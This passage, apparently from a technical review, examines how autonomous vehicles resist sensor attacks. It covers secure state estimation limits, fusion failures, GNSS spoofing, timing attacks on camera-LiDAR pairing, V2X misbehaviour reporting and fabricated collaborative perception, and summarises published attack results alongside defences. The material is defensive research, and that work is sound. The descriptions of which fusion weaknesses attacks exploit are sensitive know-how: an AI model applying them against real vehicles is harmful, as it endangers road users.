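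But independence matters again when an engineer chooses s. The theorem counts false sensors, not attackers or manipulations, so if s is three, a single common-cause attack on three sensors reaches the limit. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity in control problems*, justify the assumption that few sensors are false by pointing to the physical spread of large systems and the attacker's limited resources. This is plausible for a power grid, whose sensors may be hundreds of kilometres apart, but much less convincing for a car, whose sensors are within a few metres of each other and observe the same road.

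A more cautious engineer could treat all the sensors that one manipulation might reach as a single sensor. Mao and colleagues' model allows this, because one "sensor" in it can supply several measurements. If all 23 cameras, LiDARs and radars on Waymo's robotaxi could measure the same thing and failed separately, the car could correct at most 11 false sensors. If one deceptive object could fool every sensor of the same kind, the car would have only three groups of sensors and could correct at most one false group. The attack by Zhu and colleagues defeated all three kinds together, so against an attack like it the three groups count as one and the theorem gives no guarantee.

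Likewise, reports from other vehicles count as separate sources only if they do not share a sender or a cause.

### Noise and an imperfect model

Real sensors disagree slightly even when nobody interferes with them, so a small disagreement is not evidence of an attack. The theory therefore guarantees only an approximate answer.

In the example with three position sensors, at most one is false, and each working sensor is accurate to within 0.2 metres. Any two working sensors differ by at most 0.4 metres, so at least one pair always agrees this closely. Because at most one sensor is false, any such pair includes a working sensor, which is within 0.2 metres of the true position. The midpoint of the pair is within 0.2 metres of that sensor, so it is at most 0.4 metres from the true position, whatever the false sensor reports.

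Lee and colleagues prove the general version. If the noise is bounded and the system is 2s-sparse observable, then

size of the error in the estimated state ≤ κ × (noise bound)

where κ is a constant that depends on the system and its sensors. An attack too small to stand out from the noise may go undetected, but they also bound the error it can cause.

The size of κ matters because sensors that can determine a quantity in principle may still determine it inaccurately. For example, a position sensor can give the car's speed from two readings. If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres and they are taken a tenth of a second apart, the speed may be wrong by up to 4 metres per second. Taking them a full second apart reduces the maximum error to 0.4 metres per second, but the car must wait longer for the estimate. A check for sparse observability has the same result in both cases.

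The bound also requires a firm limit on the noise. Mishra and colleagues instead assume Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which occasionally produces large errors. For p sensors of which k may be false, their method runs a separate Kalman filter on every set of p − k sensors. It then compares each set's readings with its filter's predictions over time and accepts a set whose errors look like ordinary noise. They simulated five sensors, two of them false. Of the ten possible sets of three, only the one with no false sensors passed.

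Over a long enough period, the average squared error is very likely to be almost as low as an unattacked filter would achieve with the least informative set of p − k sensors. No method can guarantee a lower error, because an attacker could make the k false sensors report zero, leaving the vehicle with only the other p − k. The time required is a weakness for driving, because a car may be travelling at 10 metres per second while it collects evidence.

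The model of the car's motion will also be slightly wrong. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes work by Pajic and colleagues that accounts for irregular timing, delays and poor synchronisation in the estimator's settings, which makes the estimate less precise. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control in radio networks, notes that a gradual loss of accuracy can still end a safety guarantee abruptly. If a car plans to stop one metre before a crossing, an error that grows from 0.9 to 1.1 metres is a small change for the estimator but puts the car on the crossing.

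A more serious error occurs if the car does not carry out the commands that the model assumes. Someone who can falsify messages on the in-vehicle network might change the braking command as well as a sensor reading, and the vehicle would predict its motion wrongly. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues extend the theorem to this case, with up to r false actuator commands and s false sensors. The vehicle can recover its state if and only if any p − 2s of the p sensors can determine it even when any 2r of the commands are unknown. The limit of half the sensors still applies, but there is no equivalent limit for commands. Some systems could recover the state even if every command were false, because enough true sensors can show what the vehicle did without any record of the commands.

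### How much of this applies to a real car

Finding the false sensors may mean searching through a very large number of combinations, such as the more than 1.3 million ways to choose 11 false sensors from 23. Mao and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of sensors grows. Even checking whether a system is sparse observable is hard in this sense.

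Several methods reduce the work of searching for false sensors. Lee and colleagues search only when the current set of trusted sensors fails a test, so the vehicle does little extra work in normal operation. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, use a logic solver to propose which sensors are false and a second program to check whether the others fit the physics. Each failed check can rule out many other combinations. They applied the method to controlling an unmanned ground vehicle. Mishra and colleagues adapted it to Gaussian noise and tested it on simulated systems with up to 15 sensors, a third of them false. With 15 sensors, it was about ten times as fast as trying every combination. Replacing the search with an easier optimisation problem is faster, but it loses the guarantee of a correct answer, and Shoukry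 and colleagues found cases where it gave a wrong one.

Mao and colleagues also identify systems for which the problem is easy. They break the system's motion into basic patterns, one for each eigenvalue of A, and count the sensors that can observe each pattern. If each pattern has at least 2s + 1 sensors that can observe it, the vehicle can correct s false sensors in a reasonable time. For the car in the example, this means counting the position sensors. A car usually has only a few position sources, so the computing time the search needs is not a strong reason to reject the theory for localisation.

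A car's sensors measure different things, which is harder to deal with. Sparse observability accounts for this because it depends on what each remaining set of sensors can determine, but the number of false sensors a system can tolerate is often disappointingly low. Lee and colleagues simulated three connected rotating masses with five sensors, some measuring the angle of one mass and others the difference between two angles. With five sensors, a system can correct at most two false ones, but this system could correct only one. Traffic lights are a worse case, because LiDAR and radar cannot read their colour. A car has only its cameras and, in some places, a radio message from the signal. If one deception can fool all the cameras, they count as a single source, so even with the radio message the car can detect a disagreement but not resolve it.

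The most serious objection is that learned perception isn't linear. No matrix C turns the position of a pedestrian into the pixels of a camera image. Mishra and colleagues show that, without noise, their argument from error-correcting codes also works for nonlinear systems, because it only requires that different states produce different readings. An attack on s sensors is still correctable only if the state can be determined after any 2s sensors are removed, so the limit of half the sensors still holds. Other work studies estimation and control for nonlinear systems, for example *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025).

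For perception, the theory gives no practical way to check the condition. An engineer can write down A and C for a car's motion and test every set of sensors, but nobody can do the same for a neural network and every possible street scene. The theory also assumes a fixed list of quantities to estimate, whereas perception must determine how many pedestrians there are before it can estimate where they are. If the camera detects a pedestrian and the LiDAR does not, the two sensors may be giving conflicting answers, or the LiDAR may have had no view of that spot.

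The limit describes the worst possible attack, so a clumsier attack on more sensors may still be detected, as the 6-metre jump in the position sensor was. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) accepts that an attacker with exact knowledge could defeat its method, but argues that this would be very hard, because the attacker would also have to falsify the right sensors in a precise way over a series of time steps. That is a reasonable assumption about most attackers, but it means the defence depends on an estimate of their skill, not on a guarantee. Many driving systems rely on a similar assumption when they combine camera and LiDAR data in a learned network, which weights each sensor according to its training instead of counting votes.

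## Why sensor fusion stops some attacks and not others

Sensor fusion stops an attack if the sensors that still work have enough influence on the result to correct the error from the attacked one. A real vehicle uses a rule, a filter or a neural network to set how much each input counts, rather than giving every sensor the same influence, as a vote would. This balance can change from one street to the next, so the same false signal may be harmless in one place and dangerous in another.

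Anyone who relies on sensor fusion for security assumes that the sensors fail independently, that no single sensor dominates the result, and that the combined data describe the same moment. All three assumptions have failed in experiments, though mostly under conditions quite different from ordinary traffic.

### How fusion weighs its inputs

The simplest late fusion applies a fixed rule to finished detections. Cao and colleagues found such rules in Apollo and in Autoware.AI, an earlier version of Autoware. With two sensors, the designer must decide what happens when only one detects an object.

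| Rule | An attack makes one sensor detect a false object | An attack makes one sensor miss a real object |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an object if either sensor detects it | The system accepts it, and the car may brake for nothing | The other sensor still detects the object |
| Accept an object only if both sensors detect it | The system rejects it | The system loses the object, and the car may hit it |

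Neither rule stops both attacks, because a disagreement between two sensors can show that something is wrong but not which sensor is wrong. The choice of rule also affects errors that occur without an attack. Suppose each sensor independently misses 1% of pedestrians and reports a false one in 1% of scenes. The "either" rule then misses only 0.01% of pedestrians but reports a false one in about 2% of scenes, and the "both" rule reverses these figures. Designers can write subtler rules, such as preferring LiDAR for distance and the camera for labels, but every preference makes some part of the result depend on one sensor.

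A filter gives each source a weight according to its accuracy. Suppose a car combines two estimates of its sideways position, z_L from LiDAR matching and z_G from GNSS, with typical errors (standard deviations) of σ_L and σ_G. If the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average is

x̂ = w·z_G + (1 − w)·z_L, where w = σ_L² / (σ_L² + σ_G²)

A false GNSS position b metres off moves the position estimate by w × b metres, where w is the weight given to GNSS. If LiDAR matching is accurate to 0.1 metres and GNSS to 1 metre, w is about 0.01, so a false shift of 5 metres moves the estimate by only 5 centimetres. On a road with few landmarks, LiDAR matching might be accurate to only 1 metre. Then w is 0.5, and the same false shift moves the estimate by 2.5 metres, enough to put the car in the next lane.

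A Kalman filter repeats this calculation at every step and also gives weight to its own prediction. Many filters discard any reading that is too far from the prediction. This works well against wildly wrong readings as long as the prediction is right, but if the prediction is already wrong, the filter may discard correct readings and keep false ones.

A learned network has no single number like w for an engineer to inspect. How much it relies on each sensor is set during training, usually with recordings in which every sensor was working. If LiDAR nearly always supplied the right position in those recordings, the network could reach low error without learning to find it from the camera as well. The practical way to find out which sensor the network relies on most is to corrupt or remove one at a time and measure how much the accuracy falls.

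All of these designs also rely on a shared calibration record and clock. A one-degree error in the record can shift a distant pedestrian's apparent position by roughly the person's own width. The LiDAR's box and the camera's box would then barely overlap, and a late-fusion rule would treat one person as two objects, each detected by only one sensor. This would happen even with both sensors working perfectly, and adding a third sensor that relied on the same record would not resolve the disagreement.

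### When one object reaches every sensor

Separate sensors are likely to fail separately. A sticker, for example, changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it may mislead a camera while barely affecting the LiDAR. Cao and colleagues point out that none of the physical attacks published before 2021 had worked against both sensors. Their study tested whether a single object could fool both.

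They added three types of altered object (a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car) to 100 recorded road scenes and tested four pairings of a camera network with a LiDAR network. Both networks missed the object in at least 91 of the 100 scenes for every object and pairing, and in all 100 for the cone and the bench. They counted an attack as successful only when both networks missed the object, so neither of the rules in the table would have detected it in those scenes. Randomly changing the cone's surface by a similar amount, as ordinary damage might, hid it in only 8% of scenes.

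The physical tests were smaller. A LiDAR network detected an altered cube in 1 of 108 frames recorded from a real vehicle, and an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. In the miniature setting, both sensors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and the ordinary cone at only one. In the simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one in all 100.

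The best defence tested was median smoothing, which replaces each value in the sensor data with the middle value of its neighbourhood. It reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without reducing detection of ordinary cones. These rates cover only recorded scenes and one pairing of networks, taken from Apollo, and an attack counted as successful when both networks missed the traffic cone.

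In a separate test, which used the bench and a different pairing, retraining the camera network with examples of the attack reduced the rate from 100% to 69%. All these figures come from an attacker who did not adjust to the defence, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers can bypass input transformations such as smoothing. The 66% is therefore an optimistic estimate for smoothing. It can't be used to judge defences that compare the sensors with each other, because smoothing treats each sensor's data separately.

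They also suggested adding radar, but warned that it could not solve the problem completely because an object's shape affects radar too. Zhu and colleagues later hid a vehicle from all three kinds of sensor, which supports that warning. Khan and colleagues classify this as a white-box attack, so it depended on full knowledge of the target system.

The software tested in both studies is now outdated. Cao and colleagues tested only rule-based fusion, and a network that combines features from both sensors might have done better. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested two such networks, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction. These networks also use nine or ten earlier LiDAR sweeps, which could in principle reveal an object that the current data hide. An altered traffic cone, inserted digitally into nuScenes recordings, still suppressed detection in both networks.

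So neither learned fusion nor a short memory makes it safe to assume that separate sensors fail independently. However, the test gave the attacker full knowledge of each network and used no physical object. Cui and colleagues also found that the way they simulated the earlier LiDAR sweeps changed both how often the networks detected an ordinary cone and how well the attack appeared to work. This is a reason for caution about any success rate from a test that treats each frame separately.

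Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, a report funded by the US Department of Transportation. Based on simulated driving data, they judge that networks combining cameras and LiDAR have only limited resilience.

These results matter more outside the laboratory if an attacker can succeed without exact knowledge of the target system. Cao and colleagues found that an object made for one pairing of networks defeated the others about 75% of the time. But the four pairings combined only two camera networks and two LiDAR networks, so many of the transfers were between pairings that shared a network. The result is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on a commercial vehicle whose software the attacker has never seen.

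### When one sensor dominates

An attacker may not need to deceive every sensor, because two sensors that both detect an object may not both measure the same thing about it. A camera records the direction of an object but not its distance. In a simple camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at image position

u = f × X / Z

where f is a constant of the lens. A point 2 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead appears in the same place as one 1 metre to the side and 10 metres ahead. If the LiDAR reports either, the camera image is consistent with it. The two sensors are redundant for whether something is there and in which direction, but for distance the system depends mainly on the LiDAR.

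Khan and colleagues describe a study that contradicts this assumption. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) manipulated only the LiDAR data, but the result stayed consistent with the camera image, which made the attack harder to detect. As the title indicates, the attack did not require knowledge of the system's internals, so in that respect it is a more realistic threat than the object attacks. The camera does provide some check on distance, because a car looks twice as tall in the image at 10 metres as at 20, but the software needs a rough estimate of the object's size and has to use it.

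LiDAR doesn't always dominate. Cui and colleagues cite work in which an altered pattern visible only to the camera compromised networks that also used LiDAR. Which sensor dominates therefore depends on the network and the task, and can't be determined from a list of the vehicle's sensors. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues include conditions such as "camera dominates sensor fusion" in their graphs of how errors spread.

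The car's estimate of its own position is a clearer case, because the filter that produces it gives each sensor an explicit weight. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) studied false satellite (GNSS) signals, and Shen's doctoral dissertation, *Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2022), covers the same attack. This work challenged the assumption that LiDAR and inertial data would keep the fused position accurate if the GNSS signals were false. Shen considered two dangerous outcomes, the car leaving the road or driving on the wrong side of it.

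The attack worked by making the false signal dominate the fused estimate, which happened in some stretches of a recorded drive but not in others. This is consistent with how the filter weights its sources, since the outcome depends on how good the other sources are at that moment. Shen chose the public recordings in which the filter was most confident of its position, which should have made the attack harder, and also evaluated the attack on three fusion programs. But recorded drives can't show how a car would have reacted to the attack, or how that reaction would have changed its later sensor data.

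Shen proposes lane detection as a defence. A camera finds the painted lane lines and measures how far the car is from the centre of its lane. If the fused position disagrees with this measurement for long enough, the system raises an alarm and uses the lane lines to help bring the car to a safe stop. Lane lines are a sensible choice because LiDAR matching depends on other features of the surroundings, so lane detection is largely independent of the sources it checks. Shen tested the defence on recorded drives, in a simulator and on a full-size self-driving vehicle chassis. The tests included attackers who knew about the defence.

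Lane lines reveal a sideways error in the car's estimated position, but not that the car is closer to a crossing than estimated, because a straight lane looks much the same ten metres further on. They also have to be visible, which is why Shen included a night-time recording. An earlier chapter of the same dissertation shows that a deceptive patch on the road can mislead lane detection in driver-assistance systems. The defence therefore depends on GNSS and lane detection not being wrong at the same time. That is better than assuming GNSS is right, but Shen leaves simultaneous attacks on several physical sources to future work.

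### When the data come from different moments

A camera may take 30 images a second while a LiDAR completes 10 scans, so the software must decide which image belongs with which scan. It usually picks the pair with the closest time stamps and accepts it if

|t_C − t_L| ≤ δ

where t_C and t_L are the time stamps and δ is a small tolerance. What fusion needs, though, is for the true moments of capture to be close. The two conditions amount to the same thing only if the time stamps are correct. The rule does not examine the contents of the image or the scan, so it can pair genuine data from different moments.

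If an oncoming car approaches at 20 metres per second, a LiDAR scan that is a tenth of a second old shows it 2 metres from its present position. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) named this kind of attack DejaVu and measured its effect on three networks that combine a camera and LiDAR. The tests used recorded drives from nuScenes and from KITTI, a similar collection made in Karlsruhe.

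The table gives the results for cars when data from one or both sensors was one frame late. The detection scores are average precision, which falls when a network misses cars, reports false ones or puts them in the wrong place. The tracking score, multiple object tracking accuracy, also falls when the tracker confuses one car with another. A perfect score on either measure is 100.

| Network and task | No delay | Camera late | LiDAR late | Both late |
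|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, detection (KITTI) | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion, detection (nuScenes) | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| MMF-JDT, tracking (KITTI) | 82.1 | 72.4 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

The first row shows an extreme case of dominance. A late LiDAR scan reduced MVXNet's score by 88.5%, but a late camera image made no difference, and even a delay of five frames, or half a second, barely changed the score. For this task, the network relies almost entirely on LiDAR. The tracker shows the opposite pattern. A camera delay of three frames cut its score by 73%, to 22.1, and it confused one car with another 78 times instead of 10. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that tracking relies more on the rich texture of camera images, which helps the network recognise the same car again. A vehicle that uses both kinds of network may therefore depend on LiDAR to detect cars and on its camera to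 track them.

KITTI's usual standard counts a car as detected only if the predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the true one. Moving the box of a 4-metre car forward by 1 metre reduces the IoU to 0.6, which counts as a miss. Many of the cars behind the 88.5% fall may therefore have been detected in slightly the wrong place rather than missed entirely. That is still dangerous at speed, but it leaves the planner with something to avoid.

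The tracking result has a different weakness, which is that the score seems to measure whether the sensors agree with each other more than whether they are up to date. When both sensors were late by the same five frames, the score was still 80.9, nearly as high as with no delay, even though a car moving at 10 metres per second travels about 5 metres in that time. The BEVFusion results are also odd, because one frame of LiDAR delay did great damage but delays of two to five frames did no more, although older data should match the scene less well.

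Shahriar and colleagues then looked for the same weakness in hardware. They connected three small computers by automotive Ethernet, which many new vehicles use, to stand in for a camera, a LiDAR and a fusion unit. They tested the assumption that the computer attached to a sensor always reports the correct time. When the LiDAR's time stamps were false, the fusion unit paired LiDAR scans with the wrong camera images, although every scan was genuine. The testbed replayed recorded data at one frame per second, far slower than a real vehicle.

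A separate test ran Autoware in a simulator on a map of a Tokyo district. This time the assumption was that the software passing sensor data between programs delivers only fresh data from the real source. When the system received old LiDAR data instead, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and collided with it. In another case it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed, and in a third its estimate of its own position drifted until it hit a kerb. Shahriar and colleagues present these as individual cases, which show that such outcomes are possible but not how often they would occur.

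The offline scores, the testbed and the simulation come from three separate set-ups, none of which is a moving vehicle. The attacker also needs access to the vehicle's internal network and considerable knowledge of how it works, so DejaVu is a different kind of threat from a deceptive object at the roadside. An intruder with that access could do harm in many other ways, but DejaVu is notable for leaving the content of each sensor's data intact, so a check for implausible objects in one sensor's data may find nothing wrong.

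In the proposed defence, secure hardware would sign each time stamp and number the messages in order, and the vehicle would compare several independent clocks. Software would check whether the image and the scan appear to show the same moment, and whether both fit the motion that the wheels and inertial sensor report. If the system found a delay, it would give the late sensor less weight, and the car would slow down or leave more space. Shahriar and colleagues have not tested any of this. The content checks seem the most important part because they address the weakness in the pairing rule itself, while a signature can prove only which computer issued a time stamp, not that its clock was right.

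### How much of the evidence comes from fused systems

Fusion can still help against attacks despite these failures, and the BEVFusion results contain some of the best evidence for this. Across all types of object, the network's detection score fell by 10.8 points when the camera was one frame late, by 19.8 when the LiDAR was, and by 43.6 when both were late. The last loss is far more than the other two added together, as one would expect if each sensor normally makes up for some of the other's errors. The comparison involves late data, not false objects, but it shows that an intact sensor can limit the damage from a corrupted one.

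Fusion also makes an attacker's work harder. Cao and colleagues note that using separate methods against the camera and the LiDAR would cost more, be easier to notice and require precise timing. Most people who could alter a road sign could not carry out such an attack. An attack that succeeds against one sensor may fail against a vehicle with two. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a successful attack on a component does not guarantee harm at the vehicle level.

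Researchers have seldom tested whether sensor fusion stops an attack. They tried only 4 of the 59 attacks in Zhang and colleagues' review on systems that use fusion, so nobody knows whether it would have stopped the other 55. The 48 perception studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed have a similar imbalance.

| Target of the attack | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Camera alone | 17 |
| LiDAR alone | 17 |
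| Radar alone | 7 |
| System that fuses several sensors | 7 |

Even among the seven studies of fused systems, three manipulated only one sensor. The review's own simulated test used false camera and LiDAR data that matched, but the review describes the detector in that test as using LiDAR alone.

Khan and colleagues say the imbalance exists partly because experiments on several sensors require expensive equipment and expertise in several fields, and because companies rarely disclose how their fusion works. They also blame a widespread belief that redundancy alone makes fusion secure. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of more than 500 papers about robots and other machines that act in the physical world, also lists the fragility of fusion among the problems that researchers have overlooked.

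Studies of a single sensor probably exaggerate the danger to a vehicle that has several, because some of those attacks would fail once the sensors' data is fused. Weaknesses in the fusion itself may also have gone unnoticed, because few studies have examined fused systems. Calibration is a likely weakness. According to Khan and colleagues, no study in their review examined a gradual loss of calibration accuracy, although every camera-LiDAR system depends on a calibration record that could become wrong without any sensor failing.

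Developers could answer part of the question without staging an attack. They can replay their recorded drives with one sensor delayed, removed or slightly out of position, as Shahriar and colleagues did with delays. If delaying the camera data hardly changes the score, the camera is adding less protection than the developers may have assumed in their safety case. Such a test costs little and uses the developer's own software, which outside researchers can rarely examine, but it can't show how the system would respond to a clever deception.

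## Why an authenticated message can still be false

Any signed message a vehicle receives by radio can be authentic and still wrong, just as a signed time stamp can. Suppose another car reports that the road behind a parked van is clear. Whether the report is safe to use depends on four separate properties, and the first three do not guarantee the fourth.

| Property | What secures it | A report that lacks it |
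|---|---|---|
| Known origin | A certificate and a signature | Someone with a laptop poses as a car |
| No alteration on the way | The signature | Someone changes "pedestrian" to "clear" in transit |
| Freshness | A signed time stamp and the certificate's expiry date | Someone records a genuine "clear" and sends it again a minute later |
| Truth | Only evidence about the road itself | A properly registered car reports "clear" while a pedestrian is standing there |

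A signature protects only part of data integrity, because someone can falsify data before the sender signs it. Even complete integrity would not guarantee that a message is true, because a car can send a false report when nobody has falsified the data.

### What a signature proves

The sender of a signed message has two related keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may know. To sign a message m, the sender's radio unit computes a short digital fingerprint of it, H(m), and combines this with the private key to produce a signature s. The receiver then calculates

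Verify(public key, H(m), s) = valid or invalid

Changing a single digit of the message changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. But the check uses only a key, a message and a signature, so the result would be the same whether or not there was a pedestrian behind the van.

The receiver also needs a certificate showing that the public key belongs to a registered device. *Comparison of Credential Management Systems* (Chen, 2026) describes how the North American, European and Chinese systems issue these certificates. In all three, a radio unit first obtains an enrolment certificate, which serves as its legal identification. It then requests authorisation certificates, which it uses when signing messages. The systems differ in their algorithms and application procedures, but Chen found that their certificate formats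 are now fully compatible.

According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, authorisation certificates in the North American system are short-lived and don't reveal a lasting identity. Each vehicle holds several and switches between them, which makes it hard to follow one car around a city. It also means that several valid certificates may belong to the same car.

An attacker can record a message and replay it later with its signature still valid, so the receiver has to compare the signed time stamp with its own clock and reject expired certificates. The survey *Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026) cites work by Sohail and colleagues showing that replayed messages could compromise networks using DSRC, an older type of V2X radio, if receivers did not properly check that messages were recent.

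Even a proper check relies partly on the sender. Researchers use the VeReMi data set to test detectors of false V2X messages. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026), it includes vehicles that falsify their position or speed and others that deliberately send correct values late.

A registered vehicle can send false data for at least three reasons. Someone who controls its software may change the data before the radio unit signs it. One of its sensors may be faulty. Or a working sensor may be deceived, as in Jiménez and Arquero-Gallego's test with a false satellite position. The signature would be valid in all three cases. Keeping the private key in secure hardware would stop a thief from copying it, but would not prevent any of these false messages.

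### Maps and messages inside the vehicle

Maps have the same problem. A signature on a map file can show that the map company issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the company recorded a crossing in the right place or that the crossing is still there. A map error can also affect several components at once, because localisation, prediction and planning may all use the map.

CAN messages inside the vehicle carry no authentication, so even the sender's identity may be uncertain. Authentication would make it much harder for an intruder to pose as the controller. But if the genuine wheel speed sensor reported the wrong speed, the other components would still receive that speed in an authentic message.

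### What the V2X standards do about false messages

Engineers call the sending of false V2X messages misbehaviour. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026), the current European standard, defines a misbehaving device as one that sends false or misleading messages using valid certificates. The definition covers attackers and honest devices with faults, which is sensible because a receiver often can't tell them apart. The standard sorts the possible checks into five classes, and its examples include these for the position and speed that a car broadcasts:

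| What the receiver compares the message with | Example of a warning sign |
|---|---|
| Plausible values | The speed is too high for that type of vehicle |
| The sender's earlier messages | The position changes in a way that does not fit the reported speed |
| The map and other local knowledge | The car appears to be inside a building |
| The receiver's own sensors | LiDAR or radar shows the car somewhere else |
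| Other senders, or other types of message | The position conflicts with another sender's |

If a check fails, the receiving vehicle can report the sender to a central authority, with the original message as evidence. The message's signature shows which device sent the false statement. The authority can then have that device's certificates revoked, so other vehicles stop trusting it.

ETSI does not treat reporting as a real-time process. The vehicle sends its report when it next has a suitable connection, which might be the owner's home Wi-Fi, and does not wait for a reply. Revocation may protect other road users later, but it comes too late for a car that is about to pull out from behind the van. The standard leaves the developer to decide when a vehicle should report a message and how it should react in the meantime.

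The standard also lacks a specific report format for collective perception messages, in which vehicles share the objects they have detected. It does have formats for reporting false position messages, false hazard warnings and their North American equivalent, the basic safety message. ETSI's *Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection* (2020) had already covered collective perception messages in an annex, which included a list of open issues. In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) also specifies a general report format and contents for specific kinds of misbehaviour.

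### How vehicles can check one another's view of the road

A false position message misrepresents only the sender, but in collaborative perception, one dishonest participant can also affect how another car perceives a third vehicle or a pedestrian.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested the assumption that everyone who shares data is honest. They used 211 traffic scenarios from simulation and recordings of real vehicles. When the simulated vehicles shared raw data or features, one dishonest participant could add a false object or hide a real one in at least 86% of cases.

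When vehicles shared finished detections, an attacker could easily add a false object but succeeded in hiding a real one in only 0.3% of cases, because the honest vehicles' detections remained in the combined result. The same trade-off arises when a system accepts an object if either of two sensors detects it.

Their defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection, requires each vehicle to make a simple map of the road around it. Software first removes the LiDAR points that lie off the road or on the ground and groups the rest into objects. It then divides the area into three kinds of space:

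- **Occupied** space is the outline of each object.
- **Free** space is the visible ground between the sensor and the nearest object in each direction.
- **Unknown** space is everything else, such as the area behind an object or more than about 50 metres away.

The vehicles broadcast these maps. Each receiver adjusts the positions of moving objects so that all the maps describe the same moment, and then makes two checks.

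The first check compares the maps with each other. If O_i is the occupied space on one vehicle's map and F_j is the free space on another's, the conflict between them is

O_i ∩ F_j

where ∩ means the area that the two have in common. The software ignores very small conflicts, which ordinary position errors can cause. It merges the maps and marks disputed areas as unknown, except where the receiver's own map gives an answer. By default, the receiver trusts its own map.

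The second check compares the merged map with the objects that collaborative perception has detected. If a detected object lies in free space, it may be false. If an occupied space lies outside every detected object, a real object may be missing from the results.

Suppose a dishonest car makes a stationary vehicle appear in an empty junction that an honest car can see. If the dishonest car's map shows the junction as occupied, it conflicts with the honest car's map. If it shows the junction as free, the maps agree, but both show free space where the false vehicle appears. Zhang, Jin and colleagues assumed an attacker would falsify the map to avoid a conflict, so they relied on comparing the maps with the detected objects to expose the attack.

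They report that the defence detected 91.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of about 3%. In their detailed results for simulated traffic, detection rates for five kinds of attack ranged from 81% to 84%, with false positive rates from 2.0% to 5.6%, so the 91.5% figure is best treated as optimistic. False alarms were more common for small objects. The false positive rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for vehicles, which is a serious drawback in a town.

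With artificial delays in the data and a false positive rate below 5%, the defence found 60% of false detections when it adjusted the maps for timing, compared with 35% when it didn't. Errors in the vehicles' estimated positions reduced the detection rate by only about 3 percentage points.

The real-vehicle trial used three cars with LiDAR, satellite positioning and V2X radios at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle testing at the University of Michigan. Zhang, Jin and colleagues recorded eight scenarios there and later applied the attacks to the recordings. In one scenario, Apollo stopped for a car that did not exist, and in another it failed to give way to a real car and reported a collision. The defence detected the attacks at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking.

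A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 15 metres in 1.5 seconds and needs about 10 metres to stop if it brakes firmly, so the warning would be useful if the car responded within half a second. But because the attacks used recordings, the trial did not test whether a real car could respond in time.

### When no honest vehicle can see

The defence works only if at least one honest vehicle sees the affected area. The receiving car counts as one, so it is hard for an attacker to place a false object directly in front of that car. In the simulated data, the honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the receiving car and 95.6% within 30 metres. But those scenarios had three to five cooperating cars, and a real car may often have fewer nearby.

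The remaining few per cent may also matter most, because a car benefits most from another vehicle's report when it describes space the car cannot see. If the dishonest car is the only one that can see behind the parked van, that space is unknown on every honest car's map, and neither check can expose a false report about it.

The checks also depend on a correct high-definition map, because the software uses one to decide which LiDAR points lie on the road. Even when the checks find a conflict, they do not show who caused it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues suggest a majority vote, but acknowledge that this has limited value if honest vehicles are not in the majority.

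### Small errors that last

Many defences check for large discrepancies, such as an object that one vehicle detects and another does not. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) tested whether small, persistent errors could also be dangerous. The attacker in the study was a registered participant with a valid identity, so authentication offered no protection.

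Earlier defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Flagging cases at random would have detected 5%, and some of the defences did little better. The comparison included the 2023 map defence. Qingzhao Zhang was the first author of both studies, so he was reporting the limits of his own earlier work, which makes the result more credible.

To test whether the errors affected driving, Zhang, Zhang and Mao ran closed-loop simulations, in which the car's reactions changed what it sensed next. The car braked without cause in 9 of 12 runs on a clear road, losing an average of 11.7 kilometres per hour. It braked late in 4 of 10 separate runs with a real obstacle ahead. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 22 runs, but these results are stronger evidence of harm than a low detection score on recorded data would be.

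The proposed defence checks objects one at a time, concentrating on those that could affect the car's plan. For each object, it compares the data that different vehicles have shared about the small area around it. Some earlier defences compared features across the whole scene, so a disagreement about one object barely changed the total.

The new defence detected 58–84% of the attacks on simulated data at a false positive rate of 5%. On recordings from real vehicles, it detected 49–53%, which is probably a better guide to how it would perform on the road. It also flagged all 22 closed-loop runs. But it was much less successful against weaker versions of the attack, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao do not present it as a complete solution.

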